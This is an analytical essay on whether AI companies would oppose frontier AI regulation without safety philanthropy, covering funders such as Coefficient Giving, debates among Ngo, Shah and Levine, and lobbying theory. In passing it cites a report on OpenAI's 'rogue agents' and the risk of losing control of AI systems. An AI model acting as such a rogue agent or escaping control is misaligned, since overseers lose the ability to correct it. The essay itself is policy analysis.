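# Would industry oppose AI regulation if safety philanthropy had stayed out of it?

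## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Safety philanthropy is money that foundations and wealthy donors give to reduce catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), such as people using advanced systems to cause mass harm or losing control of systems that act on their own. Much of the money pays for technical research. Some pays for people who study, draft and campaign for binding frontier rules, which are laws that put enforceable duties on developers of the most capable AI models. Many AI companies and their investors have fought such rules through lobbying, public campaigns and election spending. They and their allies in government often point to the donors as a reason to distrust the rules.

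Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on tech culture who had traced more than $1 billion of spending on "existential risk" from AI to a small circle of donors. By September 2026 the Pentagon was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good by using reasoning and evidence, and many donors and staff in safety philanthropy come from it. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described attacks on the movement by several senior officials, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

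Would AI companies and investors have fought the rules just as hard if the donors had stayed out? People who work on AI policy disagree. The answer affects what donors should fund, how openly they should fund it, and how seriously a legislator should take the accusation.

### The donors and what they pay for

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched it in 2011, and their fortune supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, and Coefficient finds grants for it. Coefficient also finds grants for other donors, who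 supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, according to its chief executive, Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

AI is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving funds. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion in prospect for 2026. AI's share was about a third of the total in 2025 and is nearer half for 2026, though the 2026 figure is rough. Berger expects to give away about $2 billion in the year, and Coefficient Giving has promised half of that to global health charities (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026), so nothing would be left for farm animals or pandemics if AI took the other billion. Global health is also a major cause, and Reid (2026) announced its next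 instalment on November 30 in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

Other donors are smaller but growing. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists them with figures that are often best guesses:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1B |
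| Longview Philanthropy | Mostly the wealthy donors it advises | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

(The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient is the sum of public grants in two of its funds, so it differs from Coefficient's own $351 million.) On these numbers, one couple's fortune funds most of the field, so the field is easy to depict as a network with a single centre. The forecast for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is already too low, since the fund expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main 2026 round, some of it Moskovitz's. The OpenAI Foundation's philanthropy is hard to separate from industry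 because its wealth depends on a company that frontier rules would bind.

Whenever critics list the money, they also name Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a very large gift in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says the gift was unconditional and that the institute takes no money from Big Tech. Bankman-Fried founded the crypto exchange FTX, and critics have used his fraud conviction in their arguments ever since.

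None of these totals measures spending on policy. Coefficient's AI figure covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", and its biggest recent grants went to research: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend), and more than $70 million to Redwood Research. But the funders do say they want policy work. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna mentioned think tanks, journalism and a "talent pipeline" of people working on AI in government and civil society. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited applicants to develop policy proposals in enough detail for governments to adopt them, study liability and antitrust law, and run fellowships and training for people in government. Politico had reported on such fellowships in 2023,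 in a story about funded fellows in congressional offices.

Tallinn's fund supports a wide range of organisations. In 2026 it recommended about $1 million for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt frontier development. It also supported the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was a sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps write the bill and works to get it passed. Open Philanthropy also had a political arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles nonprofits. Critics are right that the donors pay for advocacy, but the recipients do not share one programme, since they include both think tanks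 that favour fast innovation and protesters who want development halted.

### Two views of the opposition

Opponents often describe this as regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve a private interest, usually that of the firms being regulated. A licence fee of $10 million a year would be a nuisance to a large company but could put a start-up out of business, so the large company has a reason to lobby for it. The capture accusation is that AI safety rules serve particular AI companies or a donor network rather than the public.

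The charge is easier to support against a company than against a donor, because a donor's accuser has to explain what the donor gains. The gain could be investment returns. Austin Chen, who runs the grantmaking platform Manifund, guesses in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI. Even if Chen is right, strict rules that slowed the whole industry would reduce the value of those holdings, unless the rules fell mainly on competitors.

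The interest view is that AI companies and their investors would fight any binding rule on frontier AI, no matter who proposed it, because it would cost them money or slow them down. On this view, the capture accusation is opportunistic, and opponents would have found another argument if the donors had stayed out.

On the target view, visible philanthropic funding gave opponents a target and a story they would otherwise have lacked. Without that funding, the opposition would have been smaller, slower to form or less hostile.

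Vitalik Buterin, a major donor, has come close to the target view. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he has distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute's political work and warned that big campaigns for AI safety could provoke a global backlash. But his concern was wider than the source of the money, because a campaign that ordinary members paid for could provoke the same reaction.

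Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish latent opposition, which is an interest in resisting a rule, from organised opposition, which is money and people at work against it. A company can dislike a bill for months and do nothing because it expects the bill to die or a trade association to fight it. Donors who pay for competent advocates make the bill more likely to pass, and that alone could turn latent opposition into organised opposition, even if the bill's opponents had never heard of Moskovitz.

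Organised opposition now reaches into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, it has money from AI investors and has backed a federal law that would override state AI laws (preemption) without setting an equivalent federal standard.

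Philanthropy might change any of these features of the opposition while leaving the rest alone:

- whether it exists at all
- when it starts, since a funded movement may bring bills forward by years and the resistance with them
- how strong it is, in money, staff and political favours spent
- whom it attacks: the bill's author, a rival company, or the donors
- what story opponents tell, such as lost jobs, competition with China, or a secretive network of billionaires
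- who joins, for example start-up founders or officials with no direct stake in the rule

Both views can be right about different items on that list. Companies might have lobbied against SB 1047 because of cost and also found that talking about the donors made a better argument. Forlini's reporting partly supports each view. In that account, the administration is motivated by fear of losing ground to China and fear of a fall in the stock market, neither of which depends on who funds the advocates. Yet Forlini also describes the attacks on EA as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation, and that tactic needs a movement to attack. The views conflict over how strong the opposition is and who joins it. If the donor story recruited people who would otherwise have stayed out, or persuaded investors to spend more, the target view is right about something that can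 defeat a bill. The story matters much less if it only gave the same lobbyists another argument to put in their letters.

### Three meanings of "without philanthropy"

The effect of safety philanthropy on industry opposition has to be measured against a baseline, the opposition that would have existed without it. People who argue about this effect often have different baselines in mind.

(a) Legislators introduce the same bills and equally able advocates defend them, but opponents have no foundation grants to point to. This is the clearest test of the target view, because it removes only the target. Someone else would have to fund the advocates, though, and that funder might look worse. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards (Anthropic 2026). If opponents could see only company money, they could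 more easily claim that the rules serve an AI company.

(b) If foundations had given no money at all, advocates would have been weaker and there might have been no such bills. Berger told Smith that safety organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger's job is to give that support, but at least one case supports the claim. The training programme MATS began in 2019 with a $250,000 grant and five participants. It now trains around 100 people at a time, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, some of them at government institutes. Without such programmes, legislators would have had fewer experts to call. They might still have written AI bills, but on other subjects or with looser drafting.

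(c) The third version removes the safety movement entirely, and with it Anthropic as it exists, not just the grants. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that two of the company's founders, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, got to know each other as students on a car ride spent discussing which charitable causes do the most good. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. That was an investment, so it would still have happened without grants, but probably not without the movement. Anthropic's political money would also be gone, as would many of the safety-minded staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The remaining industry might be more united against regulation, or it might have less to oppose.

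SB 1047 shows why the choice matters. Suppose nobody would have drafted the bill without foundation money. Then no company would have lobbied against it in 2024. Under meaning (b), that wouldn't show that philanthropy caused the opposition, because the companies' latent opposition could have been just as strong with no bill to lobby against. A useful answer therefore has to name both the baseline and the feature. Evidence can count for or against the claim that "with the same bills and no visible foundation money, companies would have lobbied about as hard but made different arguments." The claim that "philanthropy caused the backlash" is too vague to test in this way.

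Nobody can observe any of these baselines, and no single kind of evidence can substitute for them. Companies' responses to rules that no safety donor backed are a natural comparison, but those rules also differ in what they require and whom they apply to. Letters and speeches record the story opponents chose to tell, but not whether they would have stayed quiet without it. Spending records give dates and amounts, but Coefficient's AI commitments were on course to rise sixfold between 2024 and 2026, just as AI companies became much richer (Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion), so a jump in industry spending over those years fits either view. Experiments can isolate the effect of naming a donor, but they usually test members of the public, who don't set lobbying budgets. The people involved know more than these sources can show, but most of them have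 a side to defend. The case for either view is stronger when evidence with different weaknesses points the same way about the same feature, though on some features it may not.

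## The argument among AI safety advocates over who caused the conflict

Some AI safety researchers are among the people most willing to say that AI safety advocates created their own opposition. They have argued about it with colleagues on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites that host much of the movement's internal debate. One long exchange took place in July 2024, when SB 1047 was before the California legislature. Another took place in May 2026, when both the advocates and their opponents were putting more money into politics.

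### Ngo's theory of backlash

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, tried to explain in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) why the movement kept meeting hostility. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, favouring people who already worry about AI risk when hiring and awarding grants, and recruiting students. Every advocacy group does some of this, but Ngo thought AI safety did more of it than most because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel that time is short, and focus on elites.

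He then claimed that the world has strong defences against anyone who seems to be gaining power. Outsiders can't easily check an advocate's motives, and selfish and unselfish people both ask for money and influence. So outsiders look at who would end up with more power, and a sincere advocate meets the same suspicion as a cynical one. Ngo listed five reactions that AI safety had already provoked:

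- public criticism of decisions not to release models
- public criticism of centralised funding, such as billionaire philanthropy
- journalism that treated AI safety as something like a conspiracy
- objections from AI ethics researchers about whose values AI systems would follow
- an accelerationist movement that focused on open-source AI

The criticism of billionaires and the conspiratorial journalism fit the target view well. But most of the list is criticism from journalists, academics and the public, and Ngo did not show that any of it led a company to lobby. Only the accelerationist movement comes close to industry opposition.

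His last main claim fits poorly with the target view. He expected bigger struggles over control of AI as more people came to see it as a kind of power, and he expected people who are extremely good at winning such struggles to join in. That would happen however the advocates behaved. He advised them to do work that outsiders would see as legitimate, such as informing the public, and to care more about whether decision-makers were competent than about whether they already worried about AI. He later warned against believing that it is one's job to "ensure" that things go well, because people who believe that try to control others, provoke resistance, grow more worried and reach for more control. He did not tell advocates to give up influence, and he thought that avoiding bad publicity often did more harm than the publicity itself.

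Commenters on LessWrong criticized the comparison with other movements. One doubted that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society had sought less power than AI safety had. Ngo replied that he had written "most" advocacy groups, and that AI safety's speed and elite focus set it apart. Nobody in the discussion measured anything. Another commenter thought the backlash against environmentalism had been largely inevitable, because environmentalists wanted polluters to pay for damage and nobody likes new costs. This is the interest view applied to another industry, and it explains the polluters' hostility without reference to the environmentalists' behavior. It wouldn't explain hostility from academics, who had no such costs to fear.

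### Open source and the accelerationists

The most useful part of the discussion was about effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose, mostly online movement that wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. Many of its supporters defended open-source AI, which in this debate means models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and change. Some safety advocates had opposed publishing the weights of very capable models.

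Ngo claimed that this opposition had played a significant, perhaps the largest, part in turning e/acc from "a group of random twitter anons" into an organised political force. He argued that a movement forms more easily when it has an enemy. He had seen e/acc flags daring the government to come and take supporters' GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and he read them as a direct response to proposals for governing AI. He had also talked to several libertarians who weren't interested in internet memes but whom SB 1047 had pushed in the same direction. He compared e/acc with Silicon Valley's quarrel with the Democratic Party, in which years of grievance had only recently produced an organised effort to push back.

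A commenter who writes as Akash replied that e/acc wanted maximum speed and safety advocates did not, so the two would have clashed even if nobody had criticised open source. Akash argued that without SB 1047, somebody would eventually have proposed another specific policy that e/acc disliked, and the resistance would have organised then. Akash also asked what Ngo thought advocates should have done.

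Ngo argued that safety advocates should ask for less. He thought their proposals should leave out perhaps 20% of the situations they fear, because covering those provokes disproportionate resistance. Anyone who expects a large company or a government to cause a catastrophe, he argued, should more or less ignore open source. He expected governments, the wider public and even the companies to want regulation of AI companies within a few years, unless the proposals had become toxic by then. He thought that turning them into a referendum on open source would likely make them toxic.

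Akash mostly argued about whether organised opposition would appear, and Ngo about how large it would be and who would join, so they could both be right. Ngo's case is strongest on who would join. He pointed to Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican politician who opposed regulation but had no strong views on AI, and suggested that people who admired innovation might have put their energy into politics like his if AI safety had not been such a convenient enemy. People with no money at stake need some other reason to take up a cause, such as a good enemy, but companies already have a financial one. As another commenter pointed out, the largest supplier of open weights was Meta, which had its own business to protect.

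The flags were about chips and the libertarians were reacting to a bill, so none of this evidence is about donors. The flags would presumably have looked the same if legislators with no foundation grants behind them had made the same proposals. Ngo's account can therefore be entirely correct without supporting the claim that visible funding gave opponents their target. Under that account, philanthropy is responsible only to the extent that donors paid for proposals nobody else would have made.

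Ngo also had little evidence. When someone asked for more, he replied that no "legible evidence" came to mind and that he was relying on impressions from knowing people in both camps. Another commenter doubted that advocates could have avoided the fight, since e/acc had looked for disagreements from early on and would have reacted, perhaps a little later, to anything short of a promise that open source would be fine forever. The movement also could not have kept everyone quiet. No grantmaker, for example, was in a position to stop Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, from comparing open release to handing out nuclear weapons.

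In a talk shortly before the 2024 US election, Ngo described another source of conflict. He thought that as AI grew more powerful, almost everyone would come to worry about it, but for opposing reasons. Some people would fear anarchy, with terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, and would want central control. Others would fear that a few officials or companies would control AI, and would want it spread widely. He associated central control with Democrats and decentralisation with Republicans, and said that his own instincts leaned towards decentralisation. People who fear concentrated power see an agency that can block new models as part of the danger, which gives them a reason to oppose frontier rules that is unrelated to profits or to who funds the advocates. Ngo proposed regulation with much stronger checks and balances than a simple power of veto.

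A later reviewer on LessWrong gave *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* a score of zero for underestimating how hard polarisation is to avoid. Americans have sorted themselves socially by party, the reviewer argued, so without electoral reform any issue that becomes prominent will polarise, and advocates have to accept some polarisation to get laws passed. If so, Ngo's advice could only have delayed the polarisation. But the review was about parties and voters, and companies can lobby hard against a rule that voters in both parties like. Donor-funded advocacy also helped make AI safety prominent, so if prominence caused the polarisation, philanthropy still contributed to it, at least compared with a world in which foundations gave nothing.

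### Shah's argument

The 2026 exchange began with a passing mention of political spending in Abraham Rowe's *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026). Rowe worried that the prospect of money from Anthropic was lowering standards in EA, as FTX money had before. He was leaving his job to start a charity, and he felt that the community was nudging him towards better pay and proximity to power instead. He listed "immense, undemocratic political spending" among the things that unsettled him, and added in brackets that the enemies of AI safety were spending more too.

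Rohin Shah, who leads work on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied to the words in brackets. He suspected that these enemies existed because of the movement's own earlier attempts to gain power. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The opponents single out EA in particular.
2. Even people who argue in bad faith don't pick their targets at random, so they must have a reason.
3. The likeliest reason is the movement's intense focus on gaining influence and power.
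4. Therefore the movement probably created its own enemies.

Shah said he had no private information and that the third step was his best guess. He had echoed Rowe's word "undemocratic" but soon regretted it, because he didn't think it mattered whether the methods were democratic. He seeks influence too and didn't think doing so was wrong in itself, but he thought AI safety advocates were naive in how they went about it.

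The third step has some support from outside the thread. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field whose founders believed that a small group of very smart people could save the world without anyone's help or permission, and who wanted to work as quietly as possible to avoid setting off a race. People with that plan would naturally seek out officials and company staff before trying to persuade voters. But such quiet work could provoke only opponents who had noticed it.

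The weakest part of the argument is the move from its third step to its fourth. A reason for attacking EA rather than someone else explains the choice of target, but not why anyone wanted a target. Linch, another commenter, compared this to an adviser telling a politician that the other party keeps attacking his scandals because he has them. That is true in a sense, and useful, since a politician with fewer scandals is harder to attack. But the other party has its own objectives and would pursue them anyway. The scandals only make one line of attack easier or more effective. Linch thought that the movement's past conduct had similarly made EA a good subject for attack ads, but that the opponents' aims came from somewhere else. An EA that only asked people to give 1% of their money to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, would in Linch's view have been a much worse subject.

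Shah did not accept the compromise. He meant that the pursuit of influence was "causally upstream" of the enemies' existence, and he objected that a contest between two parties is zero-sum, so the comparison assumed the conflict it was supposed to explain. When a commenter named Cullen wrote that a powerful and coordinated movement is simply more threatening than a weak one, Shah similarly replied that there had originally been no conflict and asked what had created it.

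Shah's argument depends on the absence of a prior conflict, which could mean either that there was no organised opposition or that there was no latent opposition. He is right that there was no organised opposition, but this proves little, since there were not yet any bills to fight. For there to have been no latent opposition, companies must have had no interest in resisting binding rules until advocates started building influence, which is hard to believe of any rule that costs money or delays a product.

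He could have made a better version of the argument. Whether a company sees a rule as a threat depends partly on whether it trusts the people who will write and enforce it. Relations between advocates and companies were once close, and Ngo had noted that safety advocates helped to found three of the leading AI companies. A company might accept a testing requirement from experts it regards as friends but fight the same requirement from a movement it has come to see as a rival. The advocates' pursuit of influence would then have increased the latent opposition as well as organising it. But this could apply only to companies that had once trusted the advocates, and many investors never had such a relationship with them.

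### Levine's reply, and what it concedes

Mike Levine, who had run communications for Open Philanthropy, thought Shah was giving the opponents too much credit. They attack EA because they think it will help them win, he wrote, and they would do so even if EA sought no power. His example was the campaign against Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored an AI safety law. Bores's opponents had used money from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, to accuse Bores of being too close to Palantir. The example is good evidence that the opponents choose their messages opportunistically. But Shah had already called them bad-faith actors, and the example doesn't explain why they wanted to defeat Bores.

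When Shah kept asking what had started the conflict, Levine wrote that blaming AI safety assumes that an unregulated industry is the natural order and that any attempt at oversight is a first strike. In his view, the pursuit of power had "merely activated and organized opposition that was always latently there", because the industry had always had commercial interests and an ideological dislike of responsibility.

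The part about the natural order of things shifts the discussion from cause to blame. A health inspector who closes a dirty restaurant causes the owner's anger but has done nothing wrong. Shah could agree fully with Levine about the need for oversight and still hold that advocates had caused the opposition. He had already written that his opponents' bad faith had little bearing for him on whether EA's actions had been good. Levine's irritation is still understandable, because the exchange had begun with a complaint about "undemocratic" spending, and saying that people created their own enemies usually sounds like blaming them.

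Levine's claim about latent opposition answers Shah because, if it is right, there was never a time without a conflict of interest. He gave no evidence for it beyond what everyone knows about companies and costs. That may be enough to show that any binding rule would have met some opposition, but it can't show how much, or whether the opposition would have organised as quickly and spent as freely against different advocates.

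Levine also concedes a considerable amount with the phrase "activated and organized". If advocates did both, they affected when the opposition began and how strong it became. That leaves the interest view to explain only why latent opposition existed, and Levine plays down the advocates' effect with the word "merely". A donor deciding what to fund might care a great deal about that effect, because opposition that organises three years later, or with half the money, may be too late or too weak to stop a law.

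Still, Levine did not concede that the donors' visibility had provoked the opposition. He probably meant that any serious attempt to regulate would have provoked the same opponents, while Shah thought that this movement's behavior had made enemies that another movement might not have made. Finding out who is right would require watching how the same companies respond when other people try to regulate them.

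Tobias Häberli offered three further explanations for the attention EA receives. Its members might be more motivated and better at gaining influence by ordinary, legitimate means. Policymakers might prefer its ideas to those of AI ethics researchers, so opponents who disliked the ethics proposals even more would still see less need to fight those proposals. Or EA might compete with its opponents more directly because they have so much in common, an effect sometimes called the narcissism of small differences. Häberli expected bad-faith opponents to attack people who won influence on merit about as hard as people who used hidden influence.

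Once Shah had dropped the word "undemocratic", he and Häberli were closer than they sounded. Both thought that EA's influence attracted the attacks. Häberli thought that success was enough to attract them, however EA achieved it, while Shah thought that it mattered how EA achieved it. If Häberli is right, advocates can avoid attacks only by being ineffective, and donors might as well fund whatever works. If Shah is right, advocates could reduce the hostility by working more openly or asking for less control, and still get laws passed. Shah acknowledged that some of Häberli's explanations, if true, would count against his own claim. He didn't believe them, but agreed that he hadn't shown why.

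### Where the speakers stood

The people who blamed the advocates worked for AI companies, and one former employee of the largest donor blamed the industry. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Ngo's employer stood to gain from a weaker safety movement. The commenter did not think Ngo was writing on the company's behalf, but compared him to a tobacco company employee advising health campaigners, whose advice may be perfectly good but should come with a disclosure. Ngo had initially left out a disclosure and added one when readers objected.

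Shah works for Google, which would have to comply with any rule on frontier models. He has worked on AI safety since 2017 and says his opinions are his own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in EA, he argued against companies making firm safety commitments under public or political pressure, because ideas about the best safety measures change and because a company that wants to escape a commitment will find a way. He preferred outside auditors with good access and detailed scorecards. He was talking about voluntary promises rather than laws, but someone who doubts that pressure produces good commitments may be quicker to notice the harm it does.

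Levine led communications at Open Philanthropy for five years. According to the staff page *Mike Levine*, he joined the communications firm TSD in 2022 and first worked with organisations broadly aligned with EA, including Open Philanthropy. Politico was still quoting him as Open Philanthropy's spokesman in 2023. If the movement's pursuit of influence created its enemies, Open Philanthropy and the people who managed its reputation are partly responsible. But Levine also knows more than most researchers do about how campaigns choose their targets.

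These interests are a reason for caution, but they don't settle who is right, because people also choose employers whose outlook they share. A bigger limitation is that all of these people were on the side being opposed. Ngo, Shah and Levine could describe from experience what advocates did and how they thought about it. But they had to infer why an investor gave money to a super PAC, and none of them claimed to have been present at such a decision. Their arguments offer hypotheses, some of them good, and show how insiders reason about the problem, but they don't measure how much of the opposition philanthropy caused.

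### Shah's two challenges

Shah asked Levine two questions that the thread never settled. The first was why the opponents attack EA and not AI ethics researchers, who work on harms such as algorithmic discrimination and misinformation. If the opponents only wanted to win, he found it odd that they would pick on a movement with the power and coordinated funding to hit back. The second was what the opponents were trying to win that EA could prevent, if EA was not seeking power. Cullen replied that people attack a powerful movement because it is powerful. Ben West, another commenter, thought that AI ethics researchers had come under attack too. Shah saw those attacks as a side effect of a campaign against "wokeness".

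Answering this properly would require counting attacks by the same opponents on EA and on ethics groups over several years, and separating attacks on people and funders from criticism of proposals. The timing of the attacks would matter most. If Cullen and Häberli are right, attacks on either group should increase when its ideas look likely to become law and fade when they don't. If Shah is right, EA should attract more hostility than ethics groups whose bills are equally likely to pass, and some of that hostility should follow visible attempts to gain influence, such as placing funded fellows in congressional offices, even when there is no bill to fight. Ethics groups that depend on foundation grants would be an especially useful comparison, because opponents could attack their donors in the same way.

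In his other challenge, he asked why SB 1047 was so controversial when AI bills that were much more onerous, especially for "little tech" (start-ups and other small companies), were barely discussed. The interest view seems to predict that the costliest bill will meet the most resistance. But if that bill's costs fall on thousands of small firms without lobbyists, and a cheaper bill's costs fall on a few companies and investors that can afford a campaign, the interest view would predict louder opposition to the cheaper bill. Shah didn't name the other bills, so comparing them with SB 1047 has to start with listing them and estimating what each would have cost, and whom. The bills' chances of passing would matter too.

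"Barely discussed" is also a poor measure of opposition. Trade associations often fight bills without public controversy, so letters to legislators and lobbying reports would be better evidence than the amount of argument online. The most useful comparisons would be between similar demands from different backers, or different demands from the same backers. The interest view would gain support if opposition varied with the demands, and Shah's view would if opposition varied with the backers even when the demands were similar.

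Häberli said that SB 1047 looked fairly transparent and had followed the democratic process, and asked Shah whether earlier or unrelated attempts to gain power explained the reaction to it. If they did, opponents should have talked about the bill's backers from the start. If opponents first complained about its costs and brought up the donors months later, the donors were more likely an extra argument than the reason for the fight.

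## What theories of lobbying predict

Shah and Levine disagreed about when people who dislike a proposal will spend money and time fighting it. Economists, political scientists and sociologists studied this question for decades before anyone proposed a rule for frontier AI. They wrote about trade unions, farmers, car makers and Sunday liquor sales, but their theories also have implications for how AI companies would behave if the donors had stayed out.

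### Why a few firms organise more easily than the public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson showed that a group with a common interest won't necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and would gain. His argument depends on the idea of a collective good, which every member of a group enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. The defeat of a costly bill, for example, is a collective good for the companies it would have covered. In a large group, one member's contribution makes almost no difference and that member benefits anyway, so self-interested members all leave it to the others to pay, and nobody does.

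Olson distinguished three kinds of group:

- In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to pay for the whole effort alone.
- In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but there are so few members that they notice who isn't contributing, and they may reach a deal.
- In a "latent" group, nobody notices, so the group does nothing unless coercion or some private reward, such as members-only services, brings people in.

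(Latent opposition is a different idea, because a group of any size can have an interest in resisting a rule.)

His evidence included a count of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. About 5% of the National Association of Manufacturers' few thousand members gave about half its money. Consumers rarely organise like this, even when they have more to gain in total. In an example from OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, a pollution rule costs ten companies $8 million each and is worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. The benefits are more than forty times the costs, but the companies will lobby much harder, because few people would go to much trouble over $10.

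Only a few companies develop frontier models, and each would bear a large share of the cost of a frontier rule. They are a privileged or intermediate group in Olson's terms, so his theory implies that a bill that threatens them would be enough to make them lobby. Organising would also cost them little, since Olson noted that a group already organised for another purpose has met the costs of organising, and technology companies had trade associations long before SB 1047. Start-ups are a latent group, which fits the quiet reception of the bills that Shah thought were hardest on them. But a venture capital firm with stakes in hundreds of start-ups might pay for a campaign that no single start-up would fund.

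Olson thought that individual industries are strong on issues that matter mainly to them, such as tariffs and tax loopholes, but that the business community as a whole is a large latent group, no stronger than organised labour on broad national questions. Opposition from AI developers therefore needs little explanation, but opposition from companies that only use AI would need more.

Olson's theory is much worse at explaining the advocates. Olson wrote that it was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, meaning those that represent people other than their own supporters. The public that would benefit from safer AI is a latent group of hundreds of millions, so the theory predicts that it will have almost no lobby. The political scientist Melnick similarly concluded that, if interest groups shape the law, Olson's theory implies that people who want to breathe clean air will be systematically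 underrepresented.

Olson suggested an exception in a footnote about utopian movements. If people expect an enormous or infinite benefit, even a minute share could be worth more to one person than what they give up to help. Donors who think AI might kill everyone could reason like this, though many of them simply care about other people. Oliver (2014) objected more generally in *Paradox of Group Size* that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. Women in the United States have produced a much larger movement than paraplegics have, even though each woman's share of any gain is smaller. A cause needs enough willing contributors to get started, and one very rich couple may be enough.

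Olson's theory therefore favours the interest view on whether companies would have been inclined to oppose regulation, but not necessarily on whether they would have organised against it. The theory predicts that without donors, few people would have lobbied for rules on frontier AI, and companies might have had little reason to lobby against them.

### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson agreed that concentrated interests have an advantage, but he wanted to explain why they sometimes lose. He classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, described an early version of the scheme, and DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, listed the four names that Wilson later gave to the resulting kinds of politics:

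| | A few gain | Many gain |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics, such as unions against employers over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety rules |
| **Many pay** | Client politics, such as a subsidy for one product | Majoritarian politics, such as social security |

In Wilson's scheme, a frontier safety rule belongs in the same category as car safety, because a few developers pay for it and almost everyone gains if it prevents a catastrophe. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because somebody, such as a legislator, a campaigner or a nonprofit with a foundation grant, has to take up the cause for people who have not organised. The companies that pay will resist whoever takes it up, so the scheme also supports the interest view. But the advocates can still win. According to Gustavsson, Wilson pointed out that Congress passed car safety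 laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised businesses, and he credited such changes to dramatic events, leadership and ideas that spread through the media.

Wilson also noticed that supporters of these laws tend to build their case around an "evil" and, if possible, illustrate it with a company, an industry or a victim. They have little reason to compromise, because moral appeal wins them support. Opponents who describe safety donors as a secretive network are using the same technique against the advocates. This is a natural response to a moral campaign, regardless of who funds it.

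A chapter of a political science textbook, *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, revises Wilson's scheme and gives the donors a larger role. It classifies issues by which side has organised, because who bears the costs is partly a result of politics. By its count, a 2006 directory of Washington lobbies listed 13,776 organised interests, of which only 4% were public-interest groups. If only a rule's opponents have organised and somebody then organises its supporters, the issue becomes interest-group politics. The chapter lists delay as a tactic in both situations, but adds coalition-breaking and fear-mongering once both sides have organised.

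Safety philanthropy has done this kind of organising, so attacks meant to separate the advocates from their allies are predictable, and the donors helped provoke them. But a trade union that organised the same supporters should expect similar attacks, though the accusations would differ. On this version of the theory, philanthropy changes how companies fight mainly by making the advocates effective, and it matters less that the money comes from foundations.

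Wilson's scheme is hard to apply to AI because the effects of a rule can be unclear. DeLong reports that another reviewer, Peter Schuck, asked what happens when nobody knows where the costs and benefits will fall. A rule on the largest developers could also affect thousands of companies that build products on their models, or hardly affect them. A start-up founder who can't tell will probably rely on what other people say about the bill, including who is behind it. The target view is most plausible here, because a story about donors could recruit people who don't know their own interests. Such a story should have much less influence on a large developer with its own lawyers.

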